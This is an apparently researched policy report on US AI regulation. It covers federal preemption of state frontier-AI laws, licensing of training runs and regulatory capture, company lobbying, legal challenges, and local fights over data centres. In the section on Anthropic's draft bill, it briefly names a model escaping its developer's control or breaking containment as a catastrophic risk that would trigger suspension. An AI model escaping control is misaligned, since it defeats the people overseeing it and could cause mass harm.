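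Even some of the bill's supporters want changes. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. But the institute wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill would give the government 180 days after enactment just to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

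### The floor proposal

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws that are "more protective" than the federal act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

It will be difficult to decide which state laws are weaker than the federal FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. California's ordinary 15-day deadline is weaker, but its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is stricter. If courts compare the laws provision by provision, the 24-hour deadline might survive while the 15-day one does not. If they compare whole statutes, they will have to judge whether Illinois's compulsory audits make up for a weaker rule elsewhere in its law. Penalties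 are also hard to compare, because a $3 million state fine for a repeat violation is larger than the federal maximum for one day but smaller than the maximum for four days.

The text could settle much of this by naming the state laws that survive or the official who decides which ones do. Otherwise companies would have to follow both sets of rules until the courts decided which applied, which is close to what preemption is supposed to end.

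### The effect of the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes a broad federal ban on state AI laws unlikely in the next two years. It does not make floor preemption likely, in which federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. They would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

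If Congress stays deadlocked, state laws remain in force. States that like their own rules can therefore wait, but companies that want a single standard have to persuade both a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. The companies might well end up accepting a stricter federal law than they could have gotten in 2025.

The elections also strengthened the states themselves. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, took full control of six more state governments, and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More of the officials who would have to defend state AI laws in court now belong to the party opposed to the president's order. But the dispute is not strictly partisan, as Fiefia's bill shows, and some Democratic governors have vetoed or weakened AI bills.

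### The argument for one national rule

A model's harms can spread across the country, so it seems odd for people in Ohio to depend on safety rules set by California, where they have no vote. It also seems odd for a state with few AI companies to impose conditions on a product that the whole country uses. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

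The other argument for preemption is the cost of a patchwork of state rules, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on its own assumptions about growth. As a more concrete example, Matt Schruers, who runs the association, says some state laws require online services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information the services would need to do so.

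These problems are real, but the frontier laws are a weak example of them. Only three states have such laws, and all three use the same compute threshold. A developer could meet the reporting deadlines of all three by reporting every incident within 72 hours and the most urgent ones within 24. A start-up that trains small models has no duties under them. The 131 laws in CCIA's count cover many other uses of AI, so the cost of complying with all of them is a poor guide to what SB 53 costs a company that spends billions on computing.

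The industry's stronger argument is that each new state that passes a law can add its own requirements. Illinois added audits to a framework that California had written only a year earlier. Audits under ten slightly different standards would cost far more than submitting the same report to ten states.

### The argument for state authority

States have acted faster than Congress. By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced a federal bill in July 2026, two states had enacted frontier AI laws and a third had passed its own. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of Obernolte's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in the federal government's plans because they took too long.

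State laws also give Congress something to copy. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the Great American AI Act took most of its framework, reporting and transparency duties from the three frontier laws. Virginia is studying a scheme for independent auditors similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress had imposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, much of this state work would not have existed, and the federal bill would probably have been weaker.

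The evidence for letting states experiment is also still limited because the laws are so new. Nobody can yet say whether Illinois's audits prevent more harm than California's published frameworks, and when a state copies another's provision, that shows only that its legislators liked it.

State laws also provide a check when the federal government can act but chooses not to. An administration that dislikes regulation could neglect a federal safety law for four years, and if that law had displaced every state rule, nobody else could step in. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, therefore wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts. That would leave states free to act on new dangers.

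States, however, cannot run the classified hacking tests that the National Security Agency uses. A state can also demand information from a developer that does business in the state much more easily than it can stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

### What a federal licence would change

The fight so far has been mostly about removing state rules, and much less about what would replace them. The moratorium included no replacement. The executive order left its promised minimally burdensome standard for later, and the FTC's theory concerns accuracy. The FRONTIER Act is more substantial, with audits and an emergency power to stop a model, but it does not require approval before training.

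It would nevertheless appear to stop states from requiring approval themselves. The section on audits and verification covers any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of training, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. If California created a training licence for that purpose, section 9(b) would probably void it, and Congress would have centralised the power to license training without using it.

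Many of the current objections would be weaker against a real licence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, opposed the June draft because a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A federal agency that could inspect a developer's security and refuse a training run would meet that test far more easily than a duty to publish a plan. Some state legislators say they act only because Congress won't, and they would also have less reason to continue.

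But a licence would create a new conflict that the present laws avoid. Suppose a federal agency approved the example run and Illinois still wanted an audit of the company's precautions. Illinois could require the audit if the federal licence set only minimum requirements. If the licence set the maximum, the state could not, even if the agency approved nearly every application. Read literally, a rule that set only a minimum might even protect a state law banning the run, since a ban is arguably the most protective rule. Congress would have to say whether states could add conditions, refuse a run, or only advise the agency.

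If Congress did not specify whether a federal licence overrides state law, the courts would decide, and the licence would probably weaken the states' position. Demanding an extra report does not obviously interfere with a federal duty to publish a safety plan, but forbidding a training run that a federal agency has examined and approved interferes much more directly. However, courts in the nuclear cases also paid close attention to a state's reasons for refusing.

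A state veto would have limited effect, because a developer that Illinois refused could rent chips in Texas. States might gain more from guaranteed access to the licence application, time to comment on it and the right to enforce the licence's conditions than from a veto. None of the preemption proposals gives states a part in deciding whether a training run should begin.

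## How AI companies and independent developers respond to licensing

A federal licence would take authority from every state, but it would help some AI companies and hurt others. The most obvious cost is delay. If the developer of the example run rents 100,000 H100s at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, the rent is $4.8 million a day, or $168 million for the 35-day run. If the chips stood idle for 30 days while an agency considered the application, the developer would owe another $144 million. Google could use the waiting chips to serve customers, but a start-up that had rented them for a single run probably could not. An applicant would also have to show its designs, forecasts and security arrangements to officials and outside experts, any of whom could leak them.

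A licensing requirement would hold back a large company's competitors, especially small ones. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would add 0.2% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion a year and 20% to those of a company that spends $100 million. A large company that already does most of the required tests might therefore gain more from the requirement than it lost.

### Stigler's theory of capture

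The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and get governments to design it mainly for their benefit. Established companies especially want control over entry, because they can charge more if newcomers stay out. He noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. Companies tend to win these fights because there are few of them and each has a lot at stake, whereas each customer loses too little to bother organising.

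The theory that AI companies respond to licensing out of self-interest is hard to test because it can explain almost any position. A company may support a rule to exclude rivals or oppose it to get it weakened. One useful test is whether large companies prefer rules that burden their smaller competitors to rules that burden only themselves.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. OpenAI also wrote that month that developers below a high capability threshold should be free of licences and audits. That would have exempted most of its potential competitors, although the licensing proposal looked like a request for control over market entry because OpenAI was the clear leader at the time. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval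 before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

Stigler's theory does not easily explain the reversal, because OpenAI had stronger competitors in 2025 and therefore more reason to want a barrier to entry. Perhaps the company had realised that licensing would delay its own models first. It may also have adjusted to a new administration that disliked regulation and worried about China.

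### The fight over SB 1047

A better test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. The bill did not require a licence, though an early version would have created a new state office to oversee developers.

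OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, even though it exempted nearly all of their smaller competitors. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

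Most of the biggest companies opposed a rule that would have burdened them and spared newcomers. Their opposition does little to support the idea that they want regulation to keep others out, but it fits a simpler wish to avoid liability and expense.

The milder SB 53 passed a year later. CSIS found a similar pattern across the states, where the strictest approaches to frontier models have failed and more moderate ones have become law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The company already published detailed reports on its models, so the law probably required little extra work from it. In its endorsement, Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A company that expects to keep its own commitments has both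 public-spirited and commercial reasons to want its rivals bound by the same ones.

### OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI moved back towards supporting regulation in 2026. On 2 June it published a proposal for a federal framework, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By September its lobbyists were supporting parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report relayed by amuseonx, a conservative opinion newsletter. Chris Lehane, who speaks for OpenAI on policy, said federal rules should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Vice President Vance said he was uneasy that the leading companies were the ones asking for rules.

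The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would apply to roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. OpenAI would almost certainly be one of them, so it was supporting rules that would burden it more than most of its challengers. But it may also have been choosing the milder of two options. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted the government to review the most advanced models, whereas the bill would have private organisations hired by the companies do it.

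### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). On 16 October Politico reported that the company was showing lawmakers its own draft bill.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask the federal district court in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

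The harm thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but that bill would let the commerce secretary stop a model before the developer could challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until a judge agreed to stop it. This has obvious appeal for Anthropic, which lost the use of its two best models in June because of a letter from the Commerce Department.

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes several critics who objected that the government would rarely be able to use this power. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, said the department would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. States would also lose their power to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty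 reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the government could make few detailed rules, and auditors would not need a licence, so they might compete to offer developers the least troublesome audit.

Bullock also gave the best argument for Anthropic's caution, which is that the powers the draft weakens are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the thresholds came from California law, a court could also halt a model used only inside a company, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. He promised to revise the clause overriding state laws. He also said the draft would not replace export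 controls. If so, Anthropic could still receive another letter like the one in June, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's reported ban on suspensions by other agencies.

Anthropic had taken a firmer line in June, when it said that state rules should stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than that proposal and in places weaker than existing state law. If Bores was right, the draft did not meet Anthropic's condition for overriding state rules.

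Anthropic's June framework covers only companies that have very large training runs and either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It therefore does not look like an attempt to shut out small rivals. It fits better with what the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies accept regulation but make it weaker than the public interest requires. However, Anthropic could have written much the same text out of distrust of the current administration, so the framework alone is not enough to establish the company's motives.

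One company can considerably affect when a law passes. In October, disagreements with Anthropic held up a Senate bill on advanced AI by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). As majority leader, Thune controlled the Senate's schedule.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also funded opposing sides in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals published after the election.

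| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, its chief executive |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
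| Primary involving Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Federal filings up to 20 October show lower totals for congressional races: about $34 million for the Leading the Future network and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee raised.

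The success rates are a poor measure of which side persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost his primary by 39% to 35% even though his supporters outspent his opponents. But the attack on him also mobilised safety campaigners, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Meta, which ran a separate campaign, took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

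Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. The group and its allies still have an advantage in Congress, because they can block a bill by keeping it below 60 votes in the Senate.

AI companies and investors want different regulation, and their commercial interests also differ. Andreessen's firm invests in many young companies and gains if they can launch products cheaply. Anthropic sells a few very large models and presents safety as one of its strengths. Each can sincerely believe in a policy that also serves its commercial interest.

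### Small and open-weight developers

Supporters of licensing reply that it would not crush small companies, because high thresholds exempt them. The smaller version of the example model would fall outside every American frontier law and nearly every licensing proposal. Even a start-up that trained the full version would not need an auditor under the FRONTIER Act.

That reply deals well with the direct cost of a licence, but less well with problems that arise later. Amuseonx worries about a shortage of examiners and gives the example of three qualified firms with a nine-month queue. A growing company that reached a higher tier could then find that larger rivals had already booked the examiners' time. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the market for examiners every year. Amuseonx also proposes publishing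 waiting times, requiring written reasons for rejections, and letting developers take their evidence from one examiner to another. Those changes would probably help small companies more than raising the thresholds further.

Smaller companies also have little influence over rules that start as voluntary agreements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally approves of the September accord between the White House and six companies, but points out that future competitors had no part in writing it. A court could later treat the accord's commitments as the standard of care for the whole industry.

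Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify them, and they cannot recall the copies. After release, they could not comply with a licence that required them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. Many small companies build products on weights that a larger company has published, so they would suffer if that company had to keep its models closed, even though their own work fell far below the licensing threshold.

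Mark and Scher compare releasing a dangerous open model to giving material support to a terrorist group, because the model could reduce the money and expertise the group needs. The comparison is fair for a model that could really help someone make a biological weapon, but it would not justify restricting an ordinary open model merely because its training run was large.

### Encryption and free speech

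A company that fails to stop a licensing law in Congress can challenge it in court. The closest precedent is a 1995 lawsuit over export controls on encryption. In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and publishing the code online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. He sued after officials told him that he needed an export licence.

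A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. The court therefore considered requiring a licence to publish it a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens. An appeals panel agreed two to one in 1999, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal properly in court.

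The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing. Bernstein therefore largely got what he wanted without creating a binding precedent. Software companies had lobbied for the same change because foreign competitors were selling strong encryption freely.

Mark and Scher think AI developers would have a weaker case. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with each other, but probably not weights, which people don't use to communicate ideas to each other. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the ruling in Bernstein's favour did not cover. The text a model produces probably counts as speech, but it is the speech of the person using the model.

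If a court treated licensing as a restriction on speech, the outcome would depend largely on the grounds for refusing a licence. A rule is content-neutral if it applies regardless of the ideas expressed, and the government can justify such a rule by showing an important purpose and a reasonable connection between the rule and that purpose. A limit on training compute would probably be content-neutral. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen depends on what the model writes, so a court might require a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule.

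The government could still win under the stricter standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think a similar argument would succeed more easily for biological weapons than for the more speculative danger of losing control of an AI. Since Bernstein's case, courts have also upheld restrictions on software based on what it does. In 2008, for example, a court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

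A licensing scheme that restricts speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. ControlAI's proposal and the 2023 Senate framework include no deadline for decisions and no appeal, and the judges found similar faults in the encryption rules. Congress could add both fairly easily, but it would be harder to write clear standards for refusing a model before anyone has trained it.

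### Limits on delegated power

Developers could also argue that an agency has exceeded the authority Congress gave it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a climate rule for power plants. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a training licence would qualify, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Congress would have to make clear that the agency can stop a training run, though it would not have to list every power.

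A second ruling, in 2024, ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Suppose Congress required a licence for "training" above 10^26 FLOP and the agency decided that this included later reinforcement learning. A developer could ask a court to decide what "training" means, and the agency's technical expertise would no longer settle the question.

The agency would also need time to make rules that could survive a legal challenge. Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. These steps could take up to 240 days, nearly seven times as long as the example run, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. A developer could sue if the agency skipped a step or failed to explain its choices.

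Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of the usual rulemaking process. The government can already skip public comment on rules about military matters or when it has good cause, as it did when it tightened security checks on pilots after the September 2001 attacks. Faster rulemaking would keep up better with AI, but companies would have less chance to point out mistakes before a rule took effect.

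### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Constitutional due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a right to. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how little this protection can help when officials cite national security.

Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive such a designation, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's executives said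 it could cost the company billions of dollars.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a judge blocked one designation in March and found that the lack of notice had probably violated due process (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). The same court struck that designation down in August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

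In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this, whatever its motive, when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. It also ruled that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government needed to act quickly. It held that the dispute was about a contract rather than Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist a contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

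Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court is not known to have decided. The designation has lasted about nine months while Anthropic has fought it in court, whereas the June export controls ended in 18 days, after the company agreed to security commitments. A developer that needs a quick answer has good reason to negotiate, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court.

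The designation did not cripple Anthropic, whose reported valuation rose above $900 billion in the following months. The government also depended on the company to some extent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government kept using its special version of Claude after the designation.

A training licence would give officials more leverage over developers than a procurement ban does. Anthropic could find other customers after it lost the Pentagon's business, but a developer that lost its licence could not legally train a large model in the United States. A licensing agency might also require a model to refuse certain military tasks, and under the ruling the Pentagon might treat those refusals as manipulation. Congress would need to say which requirement prevails.

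### Threats to leave

Companies sometimes warn that they will move if the rules become too strict. During the SB 1047 debate, OpenAI said the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that it covered any company doing business in the state, so moving an office to Texas would not avoid it. SB 53 became law a year later, and the big developers based in California have kept their headquarters there. But SB 53 is milder, so SB 1047 might still have driven some people or companies away.

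Companies often choose where to train their models with little regard to where their staff work. xAI built its Memphis cluster far from its engineers in California. A state that required permission to train within its borders could therefore lose the data centre but might keep the company.

Leaving the country would be much harder. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. These shares are approximate, because the data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of global capacity, but they suggest that a developer would have few obvious places to go. It would need a site abroad with perhaps 100,000 advanced chips and enough power to run them, and it might also need American permission to export the chips.

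Encryption companies could avoid licensing more easily than AI companies can, because their programmers needed little more than offices and ordinary computers. In 1999 the American firm RSA opened an Australian branch where local programmers wrote strong encryption that RSA could sell abroad without an American export licence.

Companies may also value a large market too much to leave it. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later said it had no plans to leave.

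The threat to move training abroad could become more credible as developers build large data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, and as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given model. Congress could respond by requiring a licence for models sold in the United States, wherever they were trained, as well as for those trained there. A developer that moved its training abroad would then still need a licence unless it gave up its American customers.

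## Permits for AI data centres and local opposition

A developer that keeps its training in the United States needs a data centre there, and local and state officials issue most of the permits. In 2026 hundreds of towns and counties and several governors paused new data centres. The federal government wants data centres finished quickly but makes few of the permitting decisions.

### The permits and who grants them

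Suppose the developer of the example run wants its own site. If each of its 100,000 H100s needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling, the site will draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. It will probably need all of these permissions:

| Permission | Who usually decides in the United States | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | City or county | Use of the land, height, noise, distance from homes |
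| Environmental permits | State environmental agency | Exhaust from generators, runoff from construction, wastewater |
| Grid connection | Utility or regional grid operator, supervised by state and federal regulators | Whether the grid can carry the load, and who pays for upgrades |
| Water and sewer service | Local utility or water authority | Supply for cooling and treatment of what comes out |

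Zoning matters most at the start of a project. If the land is already zoned for data centres, the developer can build "by right", meaning officials check only that the plan follows the written rules. Otherwise the developer needs a rezoning or a special exception, which elected officials can refuse.

Residents and local governments can still challenge a project that a developer expects to build by right. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, because the zoning seemed to allow data centres, and planned four buildings there. In October 2026 it dropped the plan after residents objected and the county disputed its reading of the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Amazon also promised never to build data centres on the land.

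Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than getting zoning approval. By April 2026, large customers had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, nearly five times its record demand, though many requests were speculative. Some developers avoid the wait by building their own gas plants, which need air permits.

Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico intended for OpenAI, has had serious trouble getting its power supply approved. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe the filings in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. The developer split the power supply into two gas plants and asked for a limit on each of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. The developer then switched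 to fuel cells, which pollute far less but still need gas from a new pipeline, and the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Oracle, which is leasing the campus, had told investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

### National control over sites

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 is meant to shorten the federal part of this process. It covers data centres that would add more than 100 megawatts of load for training or running AI, so the example site would be large enough. The order directed agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review and to make federal land available. The Department of Energy then picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

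The order cannot grant a county's zoning approval or a state's air permit. A data centre on private land may need few federal permits, in which case speeding them up hardly helps.

Building on federal land avoids more of the obstacles, because counties generally can't zone it. But a private company that builds there may still have to follow state environmental rules. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require a permit for a private mine in a national forest, although the Court assumed the state could not use land-use planning to forbid the mine. The site would still need power and water.

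The federal government has more authority over the grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, preliminarily found that six regional operators had unreasonable rules for connecting loads above 50 megawatts and gave them 60 days to respond, according to FXStreet (2026). The main Texas grid lies mostly outside the commission's jurisdiction, so these orders have little effect in Texas, the largest market.

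The administration has not asked Congress to take over the siting of data centres. Its March 2026 framework would end state control of AI development but leave siting to states and localities. Trump has nonetheless said publicly that communities that oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026).

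Since early 2026, the developer of a large data centre in England has been able to ask the UK government to treat the project as nationally significant under the Planning Act 2008. If ministers agree, a minister rather than the local council decides whether to approve it. Inspectors have six months to examine the plan and three more to make a recommendation, and the minister then has three months to decide. The council can submit a report on local effects and argue its case to the inspectors. Developers choose whether to use this route, and one with a supportive council may prefer ordinary planning permission.

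Singapore, which has little land and imports nearly all its fuel, rations data centre capacity directly. It stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, then invited companies to compete for a fixed amount of power. In 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four of more than 20 applicants, judging them partly on energy efficiency and economic contribution. The whole award would not have been enough to power the example site. A second call, for at least 200 megawatts, opened in December 2025.

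Singapore's government can limit how much computing happens on its territory without examining any AI models, because it controls both land and the electricity supply. This would be hard to copy in the United States, where no authority has the same control over both.

### What residents object to

Electricity bills are the main reason data centres have become an election issue. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for much of the region from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of a recent year's price increases, or 70% of the total, to demand from data centres (Tran 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*). Tran estimates that this comes to $300 to $400 a year per household, which is probably too high because it doesn't subtract the share that businesses pay. Some analysts also blame part of the increase on PJM's forecasts, which have been wrong before.

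Data centres do not always raise electricity bills, because a utility can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Entergy, which serves Louisiana, says Meta's payments for one very large site will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. The effect on bills depends on who pays for new power lines and plants. Leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will pay, but the promise isn't binding.

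Nationally, data centres use much less water than farming, but two-thirds of those built or proposed since 2022 are in places that are already short of water. In Newton County, Georgia, people near a Meta data centre said that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began. The timing gives them good reason to suspect the construction, but doesn't prove that it was responsible. Another project used 29 million gallons over 15 months before low water pressure alerted the neighbours.

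Data centre noise comes from cooling equipment and, increasingly, from on-site gas turbines. Residents also complain of infrasound, which is too low in pitch to hear, and some suspect it harms their health. The evidence of harm is much weaker for infrasound than for ordinary noise, which a county can measure at the property line and limit.

Secrecy makes these worries harder to settle. Companies often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements covering a project's water use, power demand and sometimes the company's name. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data centre for more than a year before residents learned of it from public records. Amazon and Google have begun to drop these agreements, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

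A finished data centre also employs few people for its size, so a town may get two years of construction work but few lasting jobs. The usual response is that data centres bring in tax revenue. Loudoun County's roughly 233 data centre buildings brought in about $1.2 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, 39% of the county's budget. Few places do that well, and many give up much of the revenue in tax breaks to attract projects.

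It's harder to show that distrust of AI itself drives local opposition. Local campaigns and the official reasons for pauses mostly concern power, water and land, and many opponents would probably also fight a warehouse or a gas plant. Still, Tran cites polling in which about 60% of Trump voters worried about how fast AI is developing and nearly 80% wanted more regulation of it, and people with those views presumably have less patience for a noisy data centre.

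### Polls and votes

Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose data centres in their area (The Next Web, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*). In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, voter support has fallen from 69% in 2023 to 35% (Tom's Hardware, *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*).

Poll results on data centres depend heavily on how the question is worded. The polling firm DHM Research found that nearly 75% of Oregon voters opposed tax breaks to attract data centres, but only 36% wanted a moratorium, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). Many people seem to want the companies to pay more rather than stay away.

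Supporters of limits on data centres won at least 36 of the 41 local elections in which the issue was on the ballot in November 2026, according to the unofficial tally in Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67% of voters backed a measure aimed at a 1.4-gigawatt Meta campus, and voters also recalled the mayor. Opponents had already organised in the places that voted, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in towns that never held a vote.

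### Two county disputes

Prince William County, next to Loudoun, had one of the longest fights. The companies QTS and Compass wanted to build a complex called the Digital Gateway on more than 2,000 acres beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield. The chair of the county board supported it and lost her party's 2023 primary to an opponent of the project. That December the outgoing board approved rezoning the land anyway, after a meeting that lasted more than a day. In August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing.

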